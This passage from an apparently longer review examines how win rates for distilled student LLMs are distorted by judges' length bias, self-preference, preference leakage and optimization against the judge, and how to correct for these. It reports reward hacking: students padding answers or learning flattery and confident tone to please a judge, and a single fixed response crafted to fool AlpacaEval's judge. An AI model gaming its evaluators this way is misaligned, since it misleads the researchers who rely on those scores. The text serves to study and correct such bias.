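| Conversations, automatic labels | 59 → 94 | 27% | 63% | 64% |

A reward for length alone worked about as well as a reward learned from thousands of preferences. The judges' preference for long answers can't fully explain this. On general questions, the students trained on length averaged 118 tokens. Picking the longest of eight answers from the original model gave an average of 141 tokens, but a win rate of just 48%. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the usual penalty for moving away from the original model prevented padding and repetition, so the student had to write more descriptively. The answers may therefore have really improved, but the improvement didn't depend on the preference labels.

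The reward models seem to have picked up the bias from their data, in which the preferred answers were slightly longer on average. When Singhal and colleagues balanced the lengths in the general-question data, the reward model's accuracy fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely better than guessing, so it had apparently learned little except length. Reward models can pick up formatting biases just as easily. *From Lists to Emojis* reports that biased examples making up less than 1% of the data are enough to create a significant preference for a format.

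Feuer and colleagues examined how training on preferences affects models' other abilities. They used *direct preference optimization* (DPO), which makes preferred answers more likely and rejected ones less likely without a separate reward model. Each row gives one model's scores before and after DPO, and each model had first learned from a different set of demonstrations.

| Demonstrations | LLM judge's score | World knowledge | Instruction following | Safety |
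|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu | 4.3 → 12.4 | 25.5 → 24.5 | 43.8 → 44.5 | 50.6 → 51.0 |
| Magpie | 18.0 → 40.8 | 23.6 → 21.8 | 36.6 → 38.5 | 43.9 → 48.9 |
| UltraChat | 9.2 → 13.8 | 23.2 → 21.4 | 41.4 → 39.4 | 47.9 → 48.5 |

The judge's score more than doubled for two of the models, while all three lost some knowledge. The Magpie model became safer by 5.0 points, so its higher score may partly reflect a real improvement. But nobody could tell from the judge's score alone that safety had improved and knowledge had declined.

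A student's answers can also grow longer than its teacher's when no judge is involved in training. *When Do We Need On-Policy Distillation?* (2026) found this growth during on-policy distillation. *When EOS Tokens Disagree* (2026) traces much of it to the student and teacher using different special tokens to mark the end of an answer. The teacher gives the student's end token a low probability, so training suppresses it. Treating the two tokens as equivalent brought answers back to the teacher's length. Even accidental growth like this would raise the student's score if the judge in the final evaluation favored long answers.

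### Self-Rewarding Language Models

Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, had a model act as its own judge. They first trained Llama 2 70B, an open model from Meta, on a small set of human-written answers and examples of how to grade answers. The resulting model wrote four answers to each new prompt and gave each a score out of five. They then used DPO to train it to prefer its highest-scoring answer to its lowest-scoring one, and repeated the process with the improved model to produce a third model.

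The researchers tested all three on AlpacaEval 2.0, in which GPT-4 compares a model's answers to 805 prompts with those of GPT-4 Turbo. The third model's win rate of 20.44% was higher than those of Claude 2 (17.19%), Gemini Pro (16.85%) and GPT-4 0613, an earlier version of GPT-4 (15.76%). These models were not its teachers, but the result suggested that a model could surpass leading commercial systems largely by learning from its own judgments. The table compares win rates with answer lengths and scores on tests with answer keys.

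| Model | Win rate | Average length (characters) | Grade-school mathematics (GSM8K) | Natural Questions | Science questions (ARC) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First (no self-judging) | 9.94% | 1,092 | 60.3 | 35.5 | 57.5 |
| Second | 15.38% | 1,552 | 59.3 | 33.1 | 54.5 |
| Third | 20.44% | 2,552 | 57.7 | 31.9 | 53.1 |

The win rate doubled and the answers became 2.3 times as long, while scores on all three tests fell. Yuan and colleagues point out that the training prompts had little to do with these tests, so the declines don't show that answers to everyday requests got worse. Still, the tests give no evidence that the model became more knowledgeable or better at reasoning. They also say that their method mainly helps a model use knowledge it already has, and that length may have contributed to the results.

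Yuan and colleagues also compared answers to 50 prompts themselves, without knowing which model had written them, and their preferences agreed with GPT-4's. This makes it less likely that the result comes from a quirk of GPT-4. It does not rule out a preference for length, because people also tend to prefer longer answers and the raters could see which answer was longer.

A follow-up, *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024), attributes the growth in answer length, which it calls a "length explosion", to the judge's bias toward long answers. To counter this, the method uses the shortest of the near-best answers as the preferred one and the longest of the near-worst as the rejected one. It also trains the model to judge better. After four rounds, the win rate of an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model rose from 22.6% to 39.5%, while its average answer grew only from 1,899 to 2,003 characters.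 So a model that judges itself can win many more comparisons without writing much more, although other features of style could still account for some of the gain.

### Comparing answers as if they were equally long

To separate length from other reasons for winning, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, estimate what a model's win rate would have been if its answers had been as long as its opponent's. They fit this formula to the judge's verdicts:

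P(model wins) = σ(θ + φ × tanh(d / s) + ψ × γ)

The function σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)) turns any number into a probability. θ is the model's general advantage over its opponent, d is the difference in length, and s is the standard deviation of that difference across prompts. The coefficient φ measures how strongly length affects the verdict, and tanh flattens out for large differences, so the thousandth extra word counts for less than the hundredth. The last term accounts for some prompts being harder than others. In it, γ is a prompt's difficulty, and ψ is how much more or less that difficulty affects the model than its opponent.

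Setting d to zero in the fitted formula removes the length term and gives the *length-controlled win rate*. For example, suppose a student has θ = −0.2 and φ = 0.8, its answers are one standard deviation longer than its teacher's, and all prompts are equally hard. The length term is 0.8 × tanh(1) ≈ 0.61, so the student's win rate is σ(0.41), or 60%. At equal length it would be σ(−0.2), or 45%.

Dubois and colleagues tested length control by changing how much a model wrote. GPT-4 Turbo has a win rate of 50% against its own standard answers by definition. Asking it to be concise but complete lowered this to 22.9%, and asking for as much detail as possible raised it to 64.3%. With length control, the win rates were 41.9% and 51.6%. The concise answers still did worse, perhaps because they left out something useful.

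The adjustment also brought AlpacaEval's ranking of models closer to the ranking from users' votes on Chatbot Arena, raising the rank correlation from 0.94 to 0.98 across 38 models. A difference that large would arise by chance about 7% of the time, so the evidence for better agreement is good but not conclusive.

Controlling for length raised the win rates of Claude 2 and GPT-4 0613, whose answers averaged only 1,069 and 1,140 characters, to 28.2% and 30.2%. Two models whose answers were about as long as the self-rewarding model's lost 3.5 and 4.9 points. A similar loss would leave the self-rewarding model at around 16%, far behind Claude 2 and GPT-4 0613. This is only an estimate, since each model has its own length coefficient, but the self-rewarding model would have had to gain almost eight points from the correction to stay ahead of Claude 2.

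Human votes have the same bias. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) measured it by adding length and formatting to the formula behind Chatbot Arena's ratings. Length had by far the largest effect, with a coefficient of 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists and less for headers and bold text. After the adjustment, Grok-2-mini fell from 6th place to 18th and GPT-4o-mini from 6th to 11th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th. *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, by Chen, Chiang and colleagues, later extended the method to emojis and emotional tone. Because votes partly reflect style, Dubois and colleagues' correlation of 0.98 shows that their benchmark closely predicts how people vote, but not that it measures quality apart from style.

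Length control can't establish by itself that a student is better. *Iterative Length-Regularized Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) reports a 7-billion-parameter model with a length-controlled win rate of 50.5% against GPT-4 Turbo. The model's answers hardly grew longer during training, but its math scores fell. It may have matched GPT-4 Turbo in the judge's ratings of chat answers, which is a much narrower achievement than the "GPT-4 level" in the paper's title.

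A simpler adjustment is to calculate the win rate separately for prompts where the student wrote more and prompts where it wrote less, then average the two. Dubois and colleagues found that this *length-balanced win rate* agreed slightly less well with Chatbot Arena, at 0.95. It is also unstable if either group is small. If a student writes more on 95% of prompts, the other 5% determine half its score. A benchmark can still be gamed under either adjustment, and answers with almost no content have sometimes scored highly.

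### Newer judges

Recent papers disagree about how much length bias remains in LLM judges. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) found the bias in all five of the 2026 judges it tested, although their preference for whichever answer came first had almost disappeared. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) tested 21 judges on MT-Bench and measured a length bias of at most about 0.01 in each. It warns against generalizing from that result, which depends on one set of judging instructions and one way of measuring the bias.

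The results may also differ because extra words can be either padding or elaboration. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) found that the 15 judges it studied penalized obvious filler, but several favored answers that elaborated. The paper therefore concludes that the bias is towards apparent substance. The strongest judges were close to neutral.

*Judging the Judges* (2026) distinguished length from completeness by pairing answers with copies that had filler added, and pairing complete answers with shortened versions. All five judges preferred the complete answer to the shortened one at least 88% of the time. Most also preferred longer answers overall, but Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o penalized filler. Researchers could make such pairs from their own student's and teacher's answers to measure the bias of the judge they plan to use.

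Length bias can run in either direction, so measuring it is safer than assuming which way it runs. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested reward models on choosing between a correct and an incorrect solution to mathematics problems. An older model chose correctly 83.7% of the time when the correct solution was the wordy one and 49.5% when it was the concise one. Four newer models had the opposite weakness, and one of them chose correctly 81.2% of the time when the correct solution was concise but only 56.2% when it was wordy. *Penalizing Length* (2025) reports that some automatic measures of translation quality also penalize longer outputs. Always taking points away from the longer answer would worsen the errors of those newer models and translation measures.

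Removing the reward for length during training may not make a student's win rate trustworthy. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) argues that reward models rely on several superficial features at once, so correcting one of them pushes training towards the others. A student that can no longer gain by writing more might learn to flatter the user or sound more certain. If a paper controls only for length, comparing the student's tone and formatting before and after training would help detect such a shift.

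### When longer answers are better

The main objection to adjusting for length is that the longer answer may deserve to win. A student might have learned to explain its reasoning or to mention a risk that its teacher leaves out. The regression would attribute some of that improvement to length, because it counts useful and useless text alike. LMSYS acknowledges this problem, citing step-by-step reasoning, which can make an answer both longer and better.

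Length can also correlate with ability without causing it. *Legal Research Bench* (2026) found a correlation of about 0.7 between the length of different models' answers and their accuracy on legal questions. Yet GPT-5.5 had the second-highest accuracy with answers of about 990 words, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 2,320. The experts' reference answers averaged 536. Most of the models' extra text was headings, background and undisputed points. Adjusting for length across these models could penalize the capable ones for extra text that had little to do with their accuracy.

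Good style is arguably an improvement in its own right. A book on training from human feedback, published by Manning, argues that training that only makes models more fun to use is still valuable. This is a fair defense of a claim that users prefer the student, but not of a claim that the student knows more or reasons better than its teacher.

*JudgmentBench* (2026) shows why it is hard to determine how much length influences preferences by changing the length of answers afterward. In its original data, the better answer was almost always longer, and in one set of comparisons people preferred the better answer 70.3% of the time. When the researchers regenerated the answers so that the better one was shorter, this fell to 43.7%. The average of the two is 57%, so about a third of the original 20-point advantage over chance remains when length favors each side equally. But shortening a good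 answer may remove useful analysis, and the paper does not attribute the whole change to bias.

It is better to control length before the models write. Researchers can ask the student and the teacher for answers of about 200 words, check that both complied, and then compare the answers. A single limit might suit one model better than the other, so they should repeat the test at several lengths. If the student does better at every length, writing more is not the only reason for its advantage. Researchers should also ask the teacher for as much detail as possible under its normal conditions, in case a prompt alone is enough for it to match the student.

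Even at equal length, a confidently stated error can look as good as a fact, so important claims need checking. *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (2025) asked a model for biographies of set lengths and checked their statements. About 94.5% of statements were correct in 100-word biographies, compared with 90.5% in those of around 500 words. If the number of statements grows in proportion to length, the longer biography contains almost five times as many true statements and almost nine times as many false ones. Which is better depends on how much harm an error does, as does whether a model should abstain.

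For questions without a simple answer, graders can use a *rubric*, a list of points that a good answer should contain. In *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026), six LLM judges graded answers this way. Longer answers to the same question tended to score higher because they covered more of the required points, with correlations between length and score of 0.60 to 0.74. But one family of models wrote answers 2.3 times as long as another's, and their average scores were almost identical, at 0.875 and 0.868.

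A rubric that only lists things to include can still reward length. *Reward Bias Substitution* cites an experiment in which criteria of this kind made up 90.2% of the rubric's weight, and answers that satisfied them tended to be longer. Subtracting points for errors and irrelevant material would make it harder to score well by including everything.

### Adjusting one win rate for refusals and length

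An invented example shows how the corrections for refusals and length fit together. A judge compares a student with its teacher on 1,000 prompts and prefers the student on 560 of them, a win rate of 56%. The teacher refused 100 of the prompts. The student answered all 100 and won 95 of those comparisons. Raters who know which requests a model should refuse find that 60 of the refusals were right, so the student should have won only the other 40.

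That leaves 900 prompts that both models answered. The student won 55% (330) of the 600 comparisons in which it wrote more and 45% (135) of the other 300. A length-balanced win rate gives the two groups equal weight, as if each had 450 comparisons.

| Comparisons | Number | Student's wins | Corrected wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher refused | 100 | 95 | 40 |
| Both answered, student's answer longer | 600 | 330 | 247.5 |
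| Both answered, student's answer not longer | 300 | 135 | 202.5 |
| Total | 1,000 | 560 | 490 |

Correcting the refusals lowers the student's win rate from 56% to 50.5%, and adjusting for length lowers it to 49%. Someone who thinks the longer answers deserved to win can leave out the length adjustment, but the student's apparent lead still almost disappears.

The refusal correction assumes that the student's answers to the 60 harmful requests were harmful, and that its answers to the other 40 were better than a refusal. It also depends on how many refusals the raters judge to be right. If they judged only 50 to be right, the final figure would be 50%.

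The length adjustment assumes that the two groups of prompts are otherwise similar and that the judge's bias is equally strong whichever model writes more. The first assumption would fail if the student wrote more on subjects it knew well. Its 55% would then partly reflect knowledge, and weighting the groups equally would remove wins it had earned. Comparing the groups within each subject or repeating the test with a fixed word limit would help. Both corrections also assume that the judge has no other reason to favor the student, such as being a related model.

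The order matters because refusals are usually short. Suppose someone adjusts for length before removing the refusals. The student's answer is longer in all 100 comparisons with a refusal, so it wins 425 of 700 comparisons when longer and 135 of 300 when not. Weighting the two groups equally gives 52.9%. Subtracting the 55 undeserved wins afterwards would lower this to 47.4%, which penalizes the student twice because the length adjustment had already discounted some of those wins. Whether a refusal was right doesn't depend on its length, so researchers should score the refusals first and adjust for length only where both models answered.

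With this many comparisons, chance alone could move the corrected win rate by about three points in either direction, so a result of 49% is not evidence that the teacher is better.

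## Judges related to the student or used to train it

Even after corrections for refusals and length, a biased judge can make a win rate unfair. Researchers often use the same strong model to write training examples, rate answers during training and judge the final comparison, which can cause three separate problems.

| Problem | Example | Who benefits |
|---|---|---|
| Self-preference | GPT-4o compares its own answer with a student's | GPT-4o, which is often the teacher |
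| Preference leakage | GPT-4o judges a student that learned from GPT-4o's answers | The student |
| Optimizing against the judge | GPT-4o judges a student trained to earn high ratings from GPT-4o | The student |

If the teacher is the judge, self-preference can hide a real improvement by the student. The other two problems can make a student look better than it is.

### Self-preference

In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery and colleagues (2024) describe self-preference as a model rating its own text above other text that people consider equally good. They found it in leading models of the time, and all three models they tested could tell their own text from that of other sources more than half the time without being trained to. When the researchers fine-tuned a model to recognize its own text better or worse, its self-preference changed roughly in proportion.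 This suggests that a model favors its own text partly because it recognizes it, though a correlation can't rule out a common cause.

However, a judge may prefer its own answer because the answer is better. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) points out that a model which deserves to win every comparison with a much weaker one would choose itself every time, and early studies would have counted this as bias. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) separated justified preference from bias in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* by using tasks with verifiable answers. Stronger models chose their own answers more often, but much of that preference was justified. Harmful preference, in which a judge prefers its own wrong answer, persisted mainly on questions where the judge did badly as an answerer. Having the judge reason at length before its verdict reduced it.

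For example, take 100 questions on which exactly one of two models is right, and let one of those models be the judge.

| | Judge picks its own answer | Judge picks the other answer |
|---|---|---|
| Its own answer is right (60 questions) | 58 | 2 |
| The other answer is right (40 questions) | 14 | 26 |

The judge picks its own answer 72 times, but that answer should win 60 times. It wrongly favors itself on 35% of the questions it answered incorrectly and wrongly favors the other model on 3% of those it answered correctly. An inaccurate but unbiased judge would have similar error rates in both directions.

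The difference between the error rates still doesn't prove that the judge favors its own *text*. A judge that produces a wrong answer may also accept that answer when someone else writes it. Researchers could test this by having another model reword the judge's wrong answer before the judge grades it. The comparison is unfair to the competing model in either case, but hiding the judge's style would help only if style were the cause.

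### Preference leakage

A judge can also favor text written by another model that learned from the judge's output. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied this with GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B. Each of the three answered the same 30,000 prompts. The researchers trained a separate copy of a student model on each set of answers, then had the three large models compare the copies' responses to prompts from Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2.0. They used two students, Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 14B, in versions that had not yet learned from other chatbots.

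The *preference leakage score* measures how much better a student does when its own teacher is the judge. Let a be student A's win rate over student B when A's teacher judges, and a′ its win rate when B's teacher judges. The formula for student A simplifies to

(a − a′) / (a + a′)

The score is the average of this figure and the same figure for student B. If the two students are equally good and each teacher gives its own student 62% of the wins, then a is 62%, a′ is 38%, and the score is 24%. A score of 24% therefore corresponds to a win rate only 12 points above an even 50%.

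| Teachers, who also judge | Score with Mistral students | Score with Qwen students |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini | 23.6% | 27.9% |
| Llama and Gemini | 16.4% | 21.9% |
| GPT-4o and Llama | −0.1% | 1.7% |

The scores near zero show that GPT-4o and Llama agreed about each other's students, but they could have agreed because they share the same bias. A high score could result from bias in either judge, or from different but reasonable preferences.

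Li and colleagues then varied how the judge was related to the model that wrote the training data, using the GPT-4o and Gemini pair with Mistral students.

| Relationship | Score |
|---|---|
| The same model | 23.6% |
| The writer had learned from the judge's answers | 19.3% to 22.3% |
| Same family and series, such as GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo | 8.9% |
| Same family, different series, such as GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2.8% |

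The second row matters most in practice because the bias was almost as strong after passing through an intermediate model, and a student can be related in this way to a judge that its developers never used.

The score also depended on how the student learned. It was 23.6% for students that imitated the judge's answers but 5.2% for students that learned only from its preferences between two answers. This complicates Sharma and colleagues' finding that imitating GPT-4 worked as well as learning from its feedback. GPT-4 was also the judge in that comparison and, by Li and colleagues' figures, would have favored the imitators more.

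#### Why leakage is hard to see

Developers rarely disclose all their training data, and when Li and colleagues asked each judge to pick out its own student's answers, none did much better than guessing. The answers did contain identifiable traces, since a small classifier trained for the purpose could tell which of the three students had written an answer 82.4% of the time. Rewriting the answers to remove their characteristic style cut the score for the GPT-4o and Gemini pair from 17.5% to 9.0%, and removing formatting cut it to 9.8%. The researchers found no safe amount of related data. When they diluted it with text by people or other models, the score fell in line with the share that remained.

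Comparisons that people had already judged give stronger evidence that this is a bias and not just a difference in taste. In each pair, one answer came from a model, such as Vicuna or Alpaca, trained on output from GPT-4 or a related model. GPT-4 wrongly preferred that model's answer 17.8 percentage points more often than it wrongly preferred the other answer. Public rankings give much weaker evidence. Three Vicuna models ranked an average of 1.33 places higher on AlpacaEval, where GPT-4 is the judge, than in users' votes.

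### Judges that learned from the teacher

Because GPT-4 was expensive, many researchers trained small open models to imitate its verdicts. Such a judge has a different name and maker from its teacher but may have inherited the teacher's preferences, which Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) call *teacher preference bias* in *Assistant-Guided Mitigation of Teacher Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*. They trained Mistral 7B judges on GPT-4's verdicts and written explanations, then tested them on pairs of answers in which one was GPT-4's. People preferred GPT-4's answer in 62.8% of pairs, while the trained judges preferred it in 68.6% to 75.9%, depending on the training data.

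Ties may account for some of that gap. The human figure counts ties as not preferring GPT-4, while every label used to train the judges has a winner. If people had called 20% of the pairs ties, an unbiased judge that split those evenly would have chosen GPT-4 72.8% of the time.

A second experiment avoids this problem by comparing judges with different teachers. The test pairs came from OffsetBias, in which GPT-4 wrote the worse answer, deliberately including errors or irrelevant material made to look convincing. With one training set, a judge taught by GPT-3.5 chose correctly 26.9% of the time and one taught by GPT-4 only 18.2%. With another, the figures were 31.4% and 25.3%. Guessing would give 50%, so every judge usually preferred the worse answer, but learning from GPT-4 made judges even less able to spot GPT-4's bad answers. On ordinary tests the judges taught by GPT-4 were more accurate,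 so a researcher who chose a judge by overall accuracy would have picked the one more biased towards GPT-4.

The gap remained when Liu and colleagues kept only training examples on which GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had given the same verdict, so the written explanations must carry some of the bias. In one of their examples, GPT-4's explanation lists depth and extensive citation as strengths, and both are typical of GPT-4's own answers.

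### Optimizing against the judge

A judge that doesn't favor its own text or its students' text can still become unreliable once a student trains on its ratings. Suppose each rating is the answer's true quality plus an error, where the two are independent and each has a standard deviation of 1. If the student writes 16 answers and keeps the one with the highest rating, that rating will be about 2.5 points above average. About 1.25 points of this is quality, and the rest is error. If the judge consistently overrates some feature, such as a confident opening, training on the chosen answers will also teach the student to produce that feature.

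The judge would measure the full 2.5 points as improvement. An independent judge would measure 1.25 points on average, but one whose errors had a correlation of 0.8 with the first judge's would measure 2.25. A second judge therefore helps only to the extent that its errors differ from the first judge's.

Researchers often study this by training a student against one reward model and scoring it with a larger "gold" reward model. In *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs* (2024), for example, the first reward model learned from 20,000 comparisons and the gold model learned from the full dataset they came from. The gold model didn't score the student during training, so it can expose some exploitation of the first one. But the two models' training data overlapped, so they may share some errors.

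#### A case where two measures disagree

Tsai, Nanda and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences*, tested Direct Nash Optimization using GPT-4o both to help train the student and to judge it. In each of three rounds, the student wrote five answers per prompt and GPT-4o wrote a sixth. GPT-4o scored all six from 0 to 6. The researchers then paired high-scoring answers with lower-scoring ones and trained the student on the pairs with DPO. In the final test, GPT-4o compared the student's answers with its own.

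With Mistral 7B as the student, the share of training pairs in which the student's answer was better rose from 33.45% to 77.01%. This rise does not show that the student overtook its teacher, because in the last round GPT-4o still rated its own answers higher on average (4.66) than the student's (4.13). The pair counts explain why the two measures disagree.

| Round | Student's answer beat another of its own | Student's beat teacher's | Teacher's beat student's | Student's answer preferred, all pairs | Student's answer preferred, student–teacher pairs |
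|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19,129 | 2,273 | 42,576 | 33.45% | 5% |
| 2 | 24,943 | 5,518 | 20,450 | 59.83% | 21% |
| 3 | 18,412 | 2,581 | 6,268 | 77.01% | 29% |

Most of the pairs in the last round compared the student with itself, so it couldn't lose them. In the pairs that compared it with its teacher, GPT-4o judged that the student won 29%, up from 5%. The student remained well behind even though the scoring rule favored it. Its answer needed a lead of only one point to count as better, while the teacher's needed two. Tsai and colleagues relaxed the rule for the student to offset GPT-4o's self-preference.

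The ratings suggested that the student, Llama 3.1 8B, had overtaken GPT-4o. It began 1.58 points below GPT-4o and was 0.26 above it by the last round. About a third of that change came from lower ratings for GPT-4o's answers, which the researchers had generated in advance. The prompts may have been harder, or GPT-4o may have rated its own answers lower because the student's answers beside them had improved. In the final test, after one more round of training, the student won 388 comparisons with GPT-4o, lost 416 and tied one. That is a good result for a small model, but it doesn't show that the student surpassed its teacher.

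The same Llama student also appeared to overtake Llama 3.1 70B, a model almost nine times its size, with a length-controlled win rate against GPT-4o of 45.3% compared with 41.4% for the larger model. When the 70B model replaced GPT-4o as the rater during training, the student reached only 40.1%. GPT-4o may have given better training ratings, or it may have favored a student that had learned to match its preferences. Tsai and colleagues say their experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations, and they recommend using a judge from outside the GPT family.

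They also cite an extreme example of optimizing against a judge. One fixed response, crafted to fool the judge and given to every prompt, reached a length-controlled win rate of 86.5% on AlpacaEval 2.0.

### Feedback from a 125-million-parameter model

Tao and Li (2025), in *Your Weak LLM Is Secretly a Strong Teacher for Alignment*, report that feedback from a tiny model can match or beat feedback from people and from GPT-4. They trained OPT-125M, an old model with 125 million parameters, on half of HH-RLHF, Anthropic's collection of human preferences about helpfulness and harmlessness. OPT-125M then labeled the other half, and larger students trained on those labels, while comparison students trained on the human labels for the same half. The tiny model had therefore learned its preferences from some 50,000 human judgments.

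| Student | Score after OPT-125M's labels | Score after human labels |
|---|---|---|
| OPT-1.3B | 4.84 | 4.63 |
| OPT-2.7B | 5.59 | 5.39 |
| OPT-6.7B | 6.65 | 6.19 |
| OPT-13B | 6.91 | 6.69 |

With GPT-4's labels, the smallest student scored 4.52.

These scores came from a gold reward model, not from people. Tao and Li repeated the test with two other reward models and mostly found the same pattern, but neither model was independent of the data. The Hugging Face model card for one lists the helpfulness half of HH-RLHF among its training sets. The page for the other, OpenAssistant's *reward-model-deberta-v3-large-v2* (2023), lists HH-RLHF and the human ratings of summaries that Tao and Li used in a further experiment, where this model was the main scorer. OPT-125M and these scorers all learned to predict the same kind of human label, so they may have learned the same simplifications.

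One of the paper's examples shows how this could happen. A user asked which vegetables offer the most health benefits. The human rater chose a reply that asked whether the user meant nutrients in particular, while OPT-125M chose a list of vegetables. The reward model gave the list a much higher score. The rater may have made a mistake, but the two models would also agree if both had learned to favor direct answers.

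The most independent judge in the study was GPT-4, which compared the two kinds of student on 100 prompts for each of five student models. The win rates were all close to 50%, which supports the claim that the tiny model's labels match human ones, but not that they are better. With only 100 prompts per model, there could still be a real difference of several points either way.

OPT-125M's labels were slightly worse than the human ones, even when judged by the reward model. Where OPT-125M and the human rater disagreed, the reward model preferred OPT-125M's choice 44.3% of the time, and GPT-4 preferred it 46% of the time. These labels may still have produced a better student because of where the errors fell. Tao and Li found that OPT-125M made most of its errors on close calls, where choosing the wrong answer does little harm. When they gave a student human labels with the same number of errors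 scattered at random, it scored 3.91, compared with 4.84. So the student's gain probably reflects a real benefit, similar to the averaging out of human errors, as well as any agreement between related models.

This also helps to explain why, in the paper, training only on the OPT-125M labels that contradicted the human raters still raised the student's score by 1.79 points, compared with 2.61 for all of OPT-125M's labels. The two answers in these pairs were usually close in quality, and each student first learned to imitate the preferred answers, so it could learn how to hold a conversation from either one. The gain therefore need not mean that the small model's labels were better than people's.

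The comparison with GPT-4's feedback is less fair. GPT-4 was given a prompt, while OPT-125M had been trained on tens of thousands of examples of these particular raters' preferences. If the scorer had learned similar preferences, GPT-4's labels could score lower because they reflect a different standard for a good answer. Tao and Li do limit their conclusion to small models trained for the task.

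A follow-up makes a stronger claim on similar evidence. Afzali, Jeon and Brbić (2026), in *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger*, give each label a weight based on the small model's confidence:

weight = 2 × (σ(d) − 0.5)

Here d is the difference between the scores the small model gives the two answers. A tie has a weight of 0, and a difference of 2 has a weight of about 0.76. With human labels for only 20% of the data, this method outperformed standard training on all the human labels. Afzali and colleagues measured success by how often a reward model scored the trained student above a version that had only imitated preferred answers. They trained that version on human choices for one student and on the small model's choices for the other. If they compared each student with its own earlier version, a weaker earlier version would have made success easier.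 Having blinded human raters compare the final students directly would avoid both this problem and the reliance on reward models.

### Choosing and checking a judge

The obvious control is a judge that did not write the student's training data, rate its answers during training, or learn from a model that did. Checking who made the judge isn't enough, because some judges from other developers were trained on GPT-4's verdicts. When the judge's history is unknown, researchers can follow Li and colleagues and train a second copy of the student on another teacher's data, then have both teachers judge the two students. If each teacher ranks its own student first, the rankings reflect the teacher-student relationship more than the students' quality.

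Adding judges helps only if their biases differ. Suppose a student and its teacher are equally good, but three judges each choose the student 60% of the time because they share a bias toward its style. Even if their verdicts on individual pairs are otherwise independent, a majority vote will choose the student 65% of the time. GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 come from different companies, but they agree about each other's students, so using both on a panel might be little better than using one.

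Swapping the order of the answers cancels out a judge's preference for the first or last position. This would have helped in Tsai and colleagues' training ratings, where GPT-4o's own answer always came last. But self-preference and leakage don't depend on position, so a judge can give the same biased verdict in both orders.

Li and colleagues tried several other remedies on the pairs that people had judged. The table shows how much more often GPT-4 erred in favor of its related students than against them.

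| Remedy | Excess errors (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| None | 17.8 |
| A modified prompt | 18.3 |
| Reasoning before the verdict | 15.6 |
| Paraphrasing the answers | 18.7 |
| Adjusting scores with a separate set of examples | 7.3 |

Paraphrasing had no effect in this experiment, although removing style had roughly halved the leakage score in the other one. The most effective remedy was to measure the judge's bias and correct for it.

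Researchers can do the same with questions that have known answers. They need pairs in which the student is right and the teacher wrong, and pairs in which the reverse is true. Let e be the rate at which the judge wrongly favors the student, and f the rate at which it wrongly favors the teacher. If w is the student's observed win rate, the share of comparisons it deserved to win is

(w − e) / (1 − e − f)

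If e is 30%, f is 10% and the observed win rate is 58%, the corrected win rate is 0.28/0.60, or about 47%. If the student were exactly as good as the teacher, its observed win rate with this judge would be 60%, so 58% is slightly worse than even.

The correction assumes the judge makes errors at the same rate on the calibration questions as in the real comparison. Leakage was lowest on questions with definite answers, such as mathematics, and higher on writing and programming, so error rates from a mathematics test would tend to understate the bias on open-ended prompts.

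The error rates may also depend on whose answers the judge is reading. In *On the Shelf Life of Finetuned LLM-Judges*, Singh, Xu and colleagues (2025) trained judges on pairs of solutions to difficult mathematics problems, one correct and one incorrect. Both solutions in a pair came from the same model, so a judge could not succeed by favoring a particular model. Judges trained on solutions from weaker models, which solved about 25% of the problems, did worse on solutions from models that solved about 45%. This happened with all three base models and all three training methods. Retraining on the stronger models' solutions always helped. A judge that was accurate on the teacher's answers may therefore be less accurate on those of a student that has really improved, so calibration should include the student's answers.

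For open-ended prompts, the best available standard is usually a group of human experts who don't know which model wrote which answer. Researchers should randomize the order of the answers and give them a common format, since an expert who knows a model's habits could otherwise identify it. Experts are expensive, but they can judge just a random sample of the comparisons. Researchers can use that sample to estimate the LLM judge's two error rates on these prompts, then correct its verdicts on the rest. Experts can also be wrong, especially if training has taught the student to produce errors that people miss, but they did not write the student's training data.

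## Chance, selection and repeated testing

Even with an unbiased judge, the worse model can score higher by chance. Different questions might have favored the teacher, either model might have answered differently on another attempt, and another training run might have produced a worse student. When researchers try many students and report the one that scores highest, they select for luck as well as ability.

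### How uncertain is a two-point lead?

A score's *standard error* is roughly how far the score would typically move if the researchers drew a new set of similar questions. For a model that answers a share p of n questions correctly, it is

standard error = √(p × (1 − p) / n)

HumanEval, a programming test, has 164 questions, so a score of 50% has a standard error of about 4 points. The difference between two such scores has a standard error of almost 6 points. A lead counts as statistically significant if chance would produce one that large less than 5% of the time. Here, the lead must be about 11 points, or 1.96 standard errors.

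This calculation treats the models as if they had taken different tests. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends a *paired* comparison, which subtracts the teacher's score from the student's on each question. If s is the standard deviation of these differences, then

standard error of the lead = s / √n

The same questions tend to be hard for different models, and subtracting one model's score from the other's on each question removes that shared difficulty. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) gives typical figures for HumanEval. Averaging each model's scores over many answers to every question reduces the noise further.

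| Comparison on HumanEval | Smallest significant lead |
|---|---|
| Separate scores, one answer per question | 11 points |
| Separate scores, repeated answers | 8 points |
| Paired, one answer per question | 8 points |
| Paired, repeated answers | 2 to 4 points |

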